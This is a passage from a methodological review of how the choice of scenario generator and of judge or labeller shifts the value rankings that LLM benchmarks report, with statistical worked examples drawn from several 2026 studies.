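The published table has no error bars, but the standard errors can be roughly estimated from the definition of the score. A role pair contributes about 0.1 if the respondent follows urgency and 1.25 if it always picks the same role. With 1,546 pairs, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and a change between the two versions has a standard error of about 2 points. Flash's improvement of 5.8 points is probably more than noise, but the other three changes could easily be chance. The 3-point gap between the families also has a standard error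 of about 2 points, so it is weak evidence.

Other changes to the test had effects of a similar size. Rewording the question moved GPT-4.1's score by up to 2.5 points, and telling it the user's race or gender raised the score by 3.2 to 6.8 points.

A model doesn't always have an advantage on scenarios it wrote. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a skill test for AI agents that use images and software tools, had Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 write scenarios from the same outlines. GPT-5.4's success rate was 8 points lower on its own scenarios than on Gemini's. The rates of two Claude models were 9 points lower on GPT-5.4's scenarios, so GPT-5.4's relative advantage there was at most a point.

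### What the sensitivity score leaves out

A respondent that always favours family roles and one that always favours work would both have a sensitivity score of 125, so the score doesn't rank values or roles. To describe priorities, Shin and colleagues also estimated the share of each model's preference that went to each of five kinds of role. GPT-4.1 gave 70.3% to occupations and 16.3% to family. The paper reports these shares only for the stories that GPT-4.1 wrote, so the effect of the generator on role priorities remains unknown.

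Their test of different wordings shows that priorities can move while the sensitivity score stays the same. GPT-4.1-mini scored 80.35 both when asked which role to prioritise and when asked for a recommendation. But with the second wording, the share for occupations fell from 36.2% to 27.3% and the share for religious roles rose from 9.5% to 13.7%. GPT-4.1's nearly identical scores on the two generators' stories are therefore weak evidence that its priorities were the same.

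The benchmark also limits the generator by requiring each story to include a fixed duty and a fixed situation for both roles. In early trials, the generator received only the role names and wrote stereotypes, such as doctors who almost always appeared in life-threatening emergencies. Shin and colleagues print three such stories about a father who is also a judge. In all three, his son is in trouble with the law or his school, and GPT-4.1 chose the judge role each time. In three stories with fixed duties and situations, such as a school event or a promised Nintendo, it chose the father role twice and the judge role once. Across all role pairs, GPT-4.1's choices varied significantly more from story to story when the duties and situations were fixed.

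A generator that chooses its own subjects could therefore change the results much more than Gemini did here. The value results would change too, because GPT-4.1 cites different values for different roles. When it chose a family role, 93.4% of the values it cited were Benevolence. When it chose an occupation, 49.4% were Security and 28.1% were Benevolence. If a new generator's stories moved a tenth of all choices from occupations to family, Benevolence would rise by about 6.5 percentage points in the overall profile and Security would fall by about 4.7, even if the respondent's reasons for choosing each kind of role stayed the same.

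### Privacy scenarios from two generators

*IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice that sharing one person's data can expose other people, as with a group photo or a contact list. Each scenario comes with nine questions. Eight ask about facts, such as who would receive the data. The ninth asks whether sharing would be appropriate. The intended answer is always no, so a model's accuracy on this question is the rate at which it judges sharing inappropriate.

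Qwen2.5-72B wrote the 97 main scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 17 more as a check. The average accuracy over all nine questions barely changed, from 74.8% to 73.4%, and Hussain and colleagues conclude that the main results don't depend on the generator. The results for the ninth question, the closest of the nine to a test of values, changed much more:

| Respondent | Sides with privacy, Qwen's scenarios | Sides with privacy, Claude's scenarios |
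|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.8% | 94.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.6% | 94.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91.1% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93.4% | 94.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 88.0% | 94.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.4% | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 68.5% | 94.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 64.9% | 100% |

The average rose from 77% to 94%, possibly because Claude described more flagrant breaches of privacy, as it may also have done in AIRiskDilemmas. On the Elo scale, this is a rise of about 270 points, close to the 315-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's highest- and lowest-rated values in AIRiskDilemmas. The comparison is loose because IDP-Bench's scenarios, unlike balanced dilemmas, have an intended answer.

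The jump is also uncertain. The check had only 17 scenarios, so 94.1% means 16 out of 17. All eight models answered the same 17, so their results aren't independent confirmations. The check used one wording of each question, while the main test averaged over five, and IDP-Bench's results are sensitive to wording. The smallest model's perfect score may only mean that it says no to everything, since it scored 0% on another yes-or-no question where the right answer was always yes.

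Changing the generator had less effect on comparisons between models, but it moved first place in overall accuracy from Llama 3.1 70B to Qwen2.5 72B. Hussain and colleagues report a rank correlation of about 0.93 between the two scenario sets, but their published averages give 0.83. Own-family effects were small. When Claude's scenarios replaced Qwen's, the six Qwen models lost 1.1 points of overall accuracy on average and the two Llama models lost 2.5, so the Qwen models had no visible advantage on Qwen's scenarios.

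### Three generators in one pool

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues split the writing of their 410,000 requests among two Claude models and o3 to even out differences in style and topic, but they don't break down any result by generator.

Pooling results across generators reduces the effect of each one but doesn't show how large that effect is. Suppose one respondent favours honesty more than another by 12 points on one generator's requests and by 3 points on each of the other two. The pooled lead is 6 points, the same as if it were 6 on all three. If each generator typically shifts a respondent's result by 6 points, averaging over three generators with independent effects reduces the typical shift to about 3.5 points. If two of the three are Claude models that affect respondents identically, it falls only to about 4.5.

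Measuring the effect would not require new answers. The researchers divided the pairs of values among the three generators at random, so grouping the existing scores by generator would show roughly how much each respondent's profile changes. The source of the values would still influence all three groups, because the pairs came from a list of 3,307 values that earlier research had extracted from Claude's conversations with users.

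Zhang, Sleight and colleagues found clear differences between developers. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity, Gemini and Grok expressed emotional depth and critical thinking, and OpenAI's models expressed efficiency and technical excellence. For other values, such as business effectiveness, models from the same developer differed widely, and some expressed the value 4.5 times as often as others.

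These counts come from 43,960 requests, about a tenth of the total, on which the twelve respondents disagreed strongly. For each request, the researchers took the standard deviation of the twelve 0-to-6 scores on each of the two values and kept the request if the larger standard deviation was at least 1.5. They also removed near-duplicates, preferring requests with more disagreement.

This filter favours disagreements between groups of models. A request passes if the five Claude models score only about 3 points away from the other seven, whereas a single model would have to score 6 points away from the other eleven. The gaps between developers would therefore probably be smaller on unfiltered requests. The filter also removes requests on which every model favours the same value, and those requests would reveal a shared priority.

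Filtering can also undo the equal split between generators. If 15% of one generator's requests passed and 8.5% of the others' did, that generator would supply 47% of the filtered set. The paper doesn't give each generator's share of the filtered set.

In a separate part of the study, pass rates varied widely with the choice of requests, although the generators stayed the same. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged by majority vote whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. All five models passed on 76.1% of randomly chosen requests, on 39.3% of those where the twelve respondents disagreed strongly, and on 17.9% of those where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly among themselves.

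The compliance judges agreed only moderately. Pairs of judges gave the same verdict on 67.5% to 76.8% of 5,000 answers, and Fleiss' kappa, the version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.42. The rule for combining their verdicts had a large effect on the measured failure rate. On the requests where OpenAI's five models disagreed most, all five failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote and 49.4% of the time if one judge's objection was enough to count as a failure.

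### Differences in what generators write

Some evidence shows directly that models put different values into the text they write. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) had people and six models write new options for dilemmas, and sorted the values behind them into 16 classes. For dilemmas in which the AI acts as an adviser, the shares included:

| Value | People | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
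|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | 20.0% | 22.7% | 11.3% | 14.7% |
| Truthfulness | 11.3% | 6.7% | 14.7% | 10.0% |
| Cooperation | 7.3% | 6.0% | 10.0% | 21.3% |
| Freedom | 6.0% | 2.7% | 5.3% | 1.3% |

The percentages are consistent with a sample of about 150 values per writer, so gaps of a few points may be chance, but Llama's preference for Cooperation is too large to be. A dilemma benchmark written by Llama would probably test Cooperation often and Freedom rarely. Ratings for the rarely tested values would then be noisy, and each value would be compared with a different mix of other values than in a benchmark written by GPT-5. The study measured what models write, so it doesn't show how much a respondent's ranking would change.

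Value scores shift when the subject matter changes. *GYROval* gave twenty models scenarios about cultural values, varying the topic and the role the model played, and tested some of the models in a second language and at a second temperature setting. Absolute scores moved by more than 20% of the scale, but the models' ranking stayed largely the same. A new generator that favours different topics could plausibly cause similar shifts. *GYROval* also reviewed fourteen earlier tests of values or cultural orientation in language models and found that only three reported any statistic on measurement reliability, which helps explain why tests of the generator are so rare.

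### Ways to limit the generator's influence

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues use GPT-4o to write their benchmark's questions. They argue that the generator matters little because their templates fix each conflict and GPT-4o "only provides narration". They also checked the questions' diversity and found that those from the same template shared little wording (an average similarity of 0.188, where 1 means identical). Fixed templates are a sensible precaution, but diversity is a weak test of bias because very different stories can all make the same value the easy choice. RoleConflictBench fixes its conflicts in a similar way, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's score still moved by 5.8 points when the generator changed.

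Another way to remove the model generator is to use dilemmas that people have faced. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) took its dilemmas from online advice communities. The researcher's choice of communities then has a similar role to the choice of generator, since the study found that the trade-offs differed between communities.

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tests whether a model does what it has judged to be right, for example when a hospital employee could save three jobs by falsifying a waiting time. Claude Opus 5 wrote half of the scenarios for each kind of pressure and GPT-5.5 wrote the other half, and neither was a respondent. Under a rule set before any data were collected, if the result for one kind of pressure differs by generator, the study must treat the difference as an anomaly and report each generator's result before pooling them.

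Each scenario also has a version without the pressure, in which mundane details replace the bonus and the threatened jobs but the options stay the same. If a generator tends to make the dishonest option sound reasonable, it will probably do so in both versions, so subtracting one result from the other removes much of that effect. The model from the other developer then labelled which option was right, and it agreed with the intended answer in 262 of 288 scenarios.

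The study measures the gap between judgment and action, so it has no value ranking to compare across generators. A value benchmark could adopt the same rule by publishing each respondent's ranking separately for each generator. It could also adapt the twins by having each generator write a second version of every dilemma, with the same two options but less at stake for one value.

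## How far value results move when the judge or labeller changes

Researchers can test a new judge or labeller on stored answers. Because the answers stay the same, any change in a value profile comes from the model or person who assigned the values.

### New labels for old choices

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) changed the labeller in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* Their benchmark, ValuePrism, has 50 clinical dilemmas about four values from medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (treating patients fairly). GPT-5.2 wrote and labelled the dilemmas, and physicians revised the labels in 18 of them. Twelve models answered each dilemma ten times, and 25 physicians answered each one once.

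For every value, each option has a tag: +1 if it promotes the value, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. Holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily, for example, promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice. Subtracting the second option's tags from the first's gives a difference Δ for each value. A logistic regression then finds the four weights that best explain a respondent's choices:

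log-odds of choosing option 1 = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J

The final step converts the weights into shares that add up to 100%, with each value's share proportional to exp(w / 0.262). This makes small differences in weight look large. If one option promotes beneficence, the other promotes autonomy, and nothing else differs, a respondent whose beneficence share is double its autonomy share would choose beneficence only about 55% of the time. GPT-5.2 had the most lopsided profile of the twelve models, with 67.6% for beneficence and 6.1% for autonomy, but it would still choose beneficence only 65% of the time.

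Eight physicians then relabelled the dilemmas, two or three per dilemma, without seeing the original tags. Two physicians rating the same dilemma gave the same tag 59% of the time. In 83% of their disagreements, one physician thought an option had no bearing on a value and the other thought it did. Chandak and colleagues replaced an original tag only when more than half of its raters agreed on a different one. This changed 38 of the 400 tags. Another 142 had no majority, so the original tags stayed.

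Changing fewer than a tenth of the tags gave six of the twelve models a different top value, and only two models kept the same order for all four values. The eight physicians who changed the tags had helped to write or approve the original benchmark, so labellers new to the project might have changed more.

Comparisons with physicians were more stable. Chandak and colleagues ranked the models by how far each model's profile was from the physicians' pooled profile. The rankings under the old and new labels had a Kendall's tau of 0.788, so 7 of the 66 pairs of models changed order. Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large stayed closest to the physicians, and GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Perplexity Sonar Pro stayed furthest. This stability makes sense because new labels can change the distance between two respondents only where their choices differ.

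In a second test, the researchers erased tags at random, resetting each +1 or −1 to 0 with a fixed probability. Value shares moved by an average of 2.3 percentage points when they erased 5% of the tags, 3.5 points at 10%, 4.7 at 20% and 7.5 at 30%. The average tau for the ranking of models fell from 0.79 at 5% to 0.55 at 30%, as the number of swapped pairs rose from about 7 to about 15. Even a 2.3-point shift could reorder a profile like Mistral Large's, where justice (24.1%), autonomy (22.1%) and nonmaleficence (21.1%) are within three points of each other.

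Random erasure is a mild test in one respect, because its effect shrinks as the benchmark grows. If the 7.5-point movement came entirely from chance, using 3,000 dilemmas instead of 50 would reduce it to about 1 point. A labeller that regularly overlooks justice would distort the profile by the same amount however many dilemmas it labelled.

### Five scorers on the same answers

The models in ValuePrism answered in free text, and GPT-4o-mini identified which option each answer recommended. It agreed with a human reader on all 50 answers checked, but this task is much easier than identifying which values an answer expresses.

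In *STONIC*, 35 models each wrote short answers to 5,144 situations, giving about 175,000 usable answers. Five automatic methods then scored the same answers for Schwartz's ten values. Two of them first use a parser, a model that extracts the statements expressing a value. One passes these statements to ValueLlama, a model trained to decide whether a statement supports or opposes each value. The other passes them to a DeBERTa classifier, which decides only whether a value is present. Two more apply DeBERTa directly to the answer, one sentence by sentence and the other as a whole. The fifth, FULCRA, gives every value a positive or negative score.

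| Scorer | Highest three values, all models together | Lowest two |
|---|---|---|
| Parser + ValueLlama | Benevolence, Security, Conformity | Universalism, Power |
| Parser + DeBERTa | Universalism, Security, Conformity | Power, Achievement |
| DeBERTa, by sentence | Security, Conformity, Benevolence | Achievement, Tradition |
| DeBERTa, whole answer | Security, Conformity, Benevolence | Tradition, Achievement |
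| FULCRA | Benevolence, Security, Self-Direction | Stimulation, Tradition |

Universalism ranks ninth when ValueLlama scores the extracted statements and first when DeBERTa scores the same statements. Some of this gap comes from the scorers' different definitions. An answer that criticises the pursuit of power mentions Power without supporting it, so a scorer that detects mentions of a value should disagree with one that detects support for it. But whether scorers differ by definition or by mistake, a benchmark that used only one would report its result as the models' priorities.

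Averaging over thousands of answers did not remove these differences:

| Pair of scorers | Same top value for a single answer | Same top value for a model | Correlation between a model's two profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa by sentence / whole answer | 82% | 71% | 0.97 |
| Parser + DeBERTa / DeBERTa by sentence | 59% | 18% | 0.86 |
| Parser + ValueLlama / parser + DeBERTa | 30% | 18% | 0.39 |

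The middle pair agreed on the top value for 59% of individual answers but only 18% of models. This can happen when two scorers disagree mostly in one direction. If one labels many answers Universalism that the other labels Security, those disagreements add up across a model's answers and change its top value. The profiles still correlate at 0.86 because most of the other values stay in roughly the same order.

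The scorers also ranked the models almost identically on an exploratory index of consistency, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. This agreement is weak evidence that the scorers read values correctly, because part of the index comes from the models' forced choices, which don't depend on the scorer. *STONIC* makes the same point and doesn't use the stable ranks to validate the labels.

To check the scorers directly, three people labelled 200 of the answers, 50 from each of four sets of situations. They marked each value as absent, supported, opposed or mentioned without a clear direction, and agreed moderately on whether a value was present (Fleiss' kappa 0.415). Measured against the majority label, FULCRA had an AUROC of 0.893, the parser with DeBERTa 0.784, and the parser with ValueLlama 0.585. AUROC is the probability that a scorer rates a value that is present above one that is absent,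 and 0.5 is chance.

ValueLlama was the study's main scorer, so its low result is a concern for the headline profiles. The comparison with FULCRA is not quite fair to ValueLlama, though, because ValueLlama was trained to detect support and opposition, and FULCRA's figure covers only 91 of the 200 answers. FULCRA is also good at detecting which values are present but poor at identifying which one comes first, a weakness that AUROC does not measure. It finds several values in almost every answer, and its top two scores are typically almost tied.

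### When a judge reads one value as another

Judges tend to confuse certain values with each other, mostly in one direction. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each Schwartz value, and analysed the 20 models with reliable output. The models chose the correct main value 68.3% of the time and had it among their top three 89.2% of the time. Two other models had agreed on the correct labels. At least one of two human annotators chose the same label for 95% of the texts, and both did for 61%.

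The models labelled 29.5% of the Universalism texts as Benevolence, which covers only the welfare of people close to you, but only 2.9% of the Benevolence texts as Universalism. They labelled 16.5% of the Conformity texts as Security, against 1.9% in reverse, and 13.7% of the Tradition texts as Conformity, against 2.3% in reverse. They confused Stimulation and Hedonism about equally in both directions.

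To see what the first of these confusions does to value profiles, suppose a judge makes exactly those mistakes and no others. These are invented shares of answers that express each value:

| | True share | Share that the judge reports |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent A, Universalism | 20% | 14.4% |
| Respondent A, Benevolence | 10% | 15.6% |
| Respondent B, Universalism | 10% | 7.6% |
| Respondent B, Benevolence | 20% | 22.4% |

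Respondent A expresses Universalism twice as often as Benevolence, but the judge's labels show slightly more Benevolence. Most of this error is J(j, v), the judge's bias towards a value across all respondents, but the error does not fully cancel when respondents are compared. The judge lowers A's Universalism score by 5.6 points and B's by only 2.4, because A expresses more Universalism that can be misread. This shrinks the gap between them from 10 points to 6.8. Part of the judge's error is therefore an interaction with the respondent, even though the judge applies the same rule to both.

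Researchers can recover the true share of each value if they know how often the judge makes each mistake. The reported share of Universalism is 0.705 × true Universalism + 0.029 × true Benevolence. Solving this together with the similar equation for Benevolence gives both true shares. With ten values there are ten equations. The error rates have to come from human-labelled answers in the same benchmark, since they could be very different for another kind of text.

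The 1,000 texts were balanced, so any imbalance in the models' labels came from the models. Together they overstated Openness to Change (Self-Direction, Stimulation and Hedonism) by 4.9 percentage points and understated Conservation (Security, Conformity and Tradition) by 3.0. Individual models made much larger errors on particular values, with Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelling 80% of the Universalism texts as Benevolence. Gemma-4-26B, the most accurate model at 85.9%, made most of the common mistakes relatively rarely.

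The average similarity between two models' error patterns was 0.634 within a family and 0.621 across families, a difference that chance easily explains. Excluding judges from the respondent's own family, or picking one judge from each family, would therefore do little about this problem, so a benchmark has to check each judge individually.

These error rates might not carry over to benchmark judges. The models saw only the names of the values and had to choose one main value per text. A judge given definitions would probably do better. But Chetvergov and colleagues kept only texts on which the two labelling models agreed, and real answers to dilemmas are likely to be less clear.

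*Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with six expert analysts. Each model read transcripts of 12 two-hour interviews with people in China and named the top three Schwartz values in each, under eight combinations of prompt and transcript length. All four models were biased towards Security, choosing it much more often than the experts did.

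If these models were the judges in a value benchmark, they would probably judge every respondent to be more concerned with Security than the experts would. But the experts are an imperfect standard, because their agreement was low (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.389). Kostina and colleagues suggest that some of the extra Security labels may be insights the experts missed.

### What centring removes

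Some studies try to remove judge effects by centring the scores. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues took the scores GPT-4o gave each respondent, on a scale from 1 to 6, and subtracted that respondent's average over all 2,880 ratings (1,440 answers with two values each). To build a value profile, they then subtracted the average of the profile's ten value scores.

Centring removes anything that raises or lowers all of a respondent's scores equally, such as a generous judge or a respondent whose long answers seem to support every value. It would also remove favouritism if GPT-4o scored GPT models higher by the same amount on all ten values. But centring discards a real difference too, because a respondent that acts strongly on every value ends up with the same profile as one that acts weakly on all of them.

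Centring cannot remove a judge's bias towards a particular value. Suppose GPT-4o scores Security 0.6 points too high for everyone. This raises the average of the ten values by 0.06, so after centring, Security is 0.54 too high and each of the other nine values is 0.06 too low. Centring also cannot remove a bias that applies to one value and one respondent, RJ(r, j, v).

Comparing two conditions can remove much of the judge error that remains after centring. When Zhang and colleagues subtract a respondent's ordinary profile from its profile under pressure, the 0.54 points disappear if GPT-4o makes the same mistake in both. That is hard to guarantee, because the pressure prompt describes an emergency in which delay would bring "total systemic failure" and requires an immediate choice. Under pressure, Security scores rose in all ten models, by an average of 0.58 points. The models may have shifted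 towards Security, or GPT-4o may count any attempt to avert a disaster as Security. Having a second judge score the pressure answers would help distinguish these explanations, but GPT-4o produced every main score in the study.

Centring corrects only for a shift in the origin of the scores, so it also doesn't help when a new judge orders the answers differently. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), an analysis of 14,882 judgments, separates three changes between an old judge and its replacement. The origin can move, which shifts all scores up or down. The direction can move, so that the judge rewards different things. The resolution can also change, so that the judge distinguishes answers more or less finely. The paper recommends adjusting the scores only if the origin moved, regrading the answers if their ranks changed, and not using the new judge if it can no longer tell answers apart.

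### Agreement and accuracy

Researchers usually validate a value judge by measuring how well it agrees with people, and the statistic they choose determines which errors they can detect. When Zhang and colleagues checked GPT-4o on 150 answers, it agreed with the student raters about as well as they agreed with one another, but its scores correlated more strongly with Qwen3.6-plus's (0.804) than with the students' (0.748). The two models may score more consistently than the students, or they may share some mistakes.

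These correlations cannot reveal a bias towards Security, because the researchers calculated each one within a single value and then averaged the results over the ten values. A judge that scored Security a full point too high on every answer would have the same correlation as one that scored it correctly. Publishing each scorer's average for each value, on the same 150 answers, would show any such bias.

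Cohen's kappa counts such errors but does not show their direction. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) tested whether models' advice follows the values they profess. Their judge used GPT-4.1-mini to detect values and GPT-4.1 to decide whether the text encouraged or discouraged each one. Its kappa with human labels was about 0.62 on 240 examples. The kappa between two people was 0.75 for detecting values and 0.81 for the full labels, so the judge was noticeably less reliable than a second person.

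Whether a kappa of 0.62 is good enough depends on the claim. Rakshit and colleagues found that writing out reasoning first lowered GPT-4o's match with its professed values from 0.453 to 0.415 (1 is a perfect match) across 500 scenarios. Random errors by the judge largely average out over that many scenarios, and they tend to make a real difference look smaller. But if the judge detects values more easily in one style of advice than in the other, more scenarios would not help. Separate tables showing which values the judge confuses in each style would address this better than a higher kappa.

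### Panels of judges

Kostina and colleagues also combined the rankings of three models at a time and measured their overlap with the experts' top three values (the F1 score, out of 100). These panels scored about 55.5, which was 9.5 points above the average single model (about 46) but slightly below the best one, Qwen3 (56.6). The experts, each compared with the rest, scored 58.2.

Voting can amplify a bias that the judges share. Suppose half of careful human readers would read an ambiguous answer as Security, but each judge has a 60% chance of doing so. If the judges err independently, a majority of three picks Security 65% of the time and a majority of nine 73% of the time. Averaging the nine verdicts keeps the figure at 60%, so reporting the share of judges who chose each value is safer than reporting a single majority label. The voting rule can make a large difference in practice, as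 it did for the compliance judges of Zhang, Sleight and colleagues.

Kohli's nine judges from seven families were equivalent to only about two independent votes. Asking one judge repeatedly helps even less. Yang and colleagues found that juries made of repeated samples add little when the errors are correlated.

Comparisons between conditions tend to change less than absolute profiles when the judge changes. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compares advice that models give through personas with advice they generate in a native language. GPT-4o scored the advice, and Claude Sonnet 5 then rescored a subset covering 100 prompts, 12 languages and three models. The two judges agreed on the direction of the difference for 12 of 13 features of style and behaviour, and also for 12 of 13 when GPT-4o had written the advice. The features were not values, and agreement on direction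 is a weaker result than agreement on size. A value benchmark could run the same check on its stored answers.
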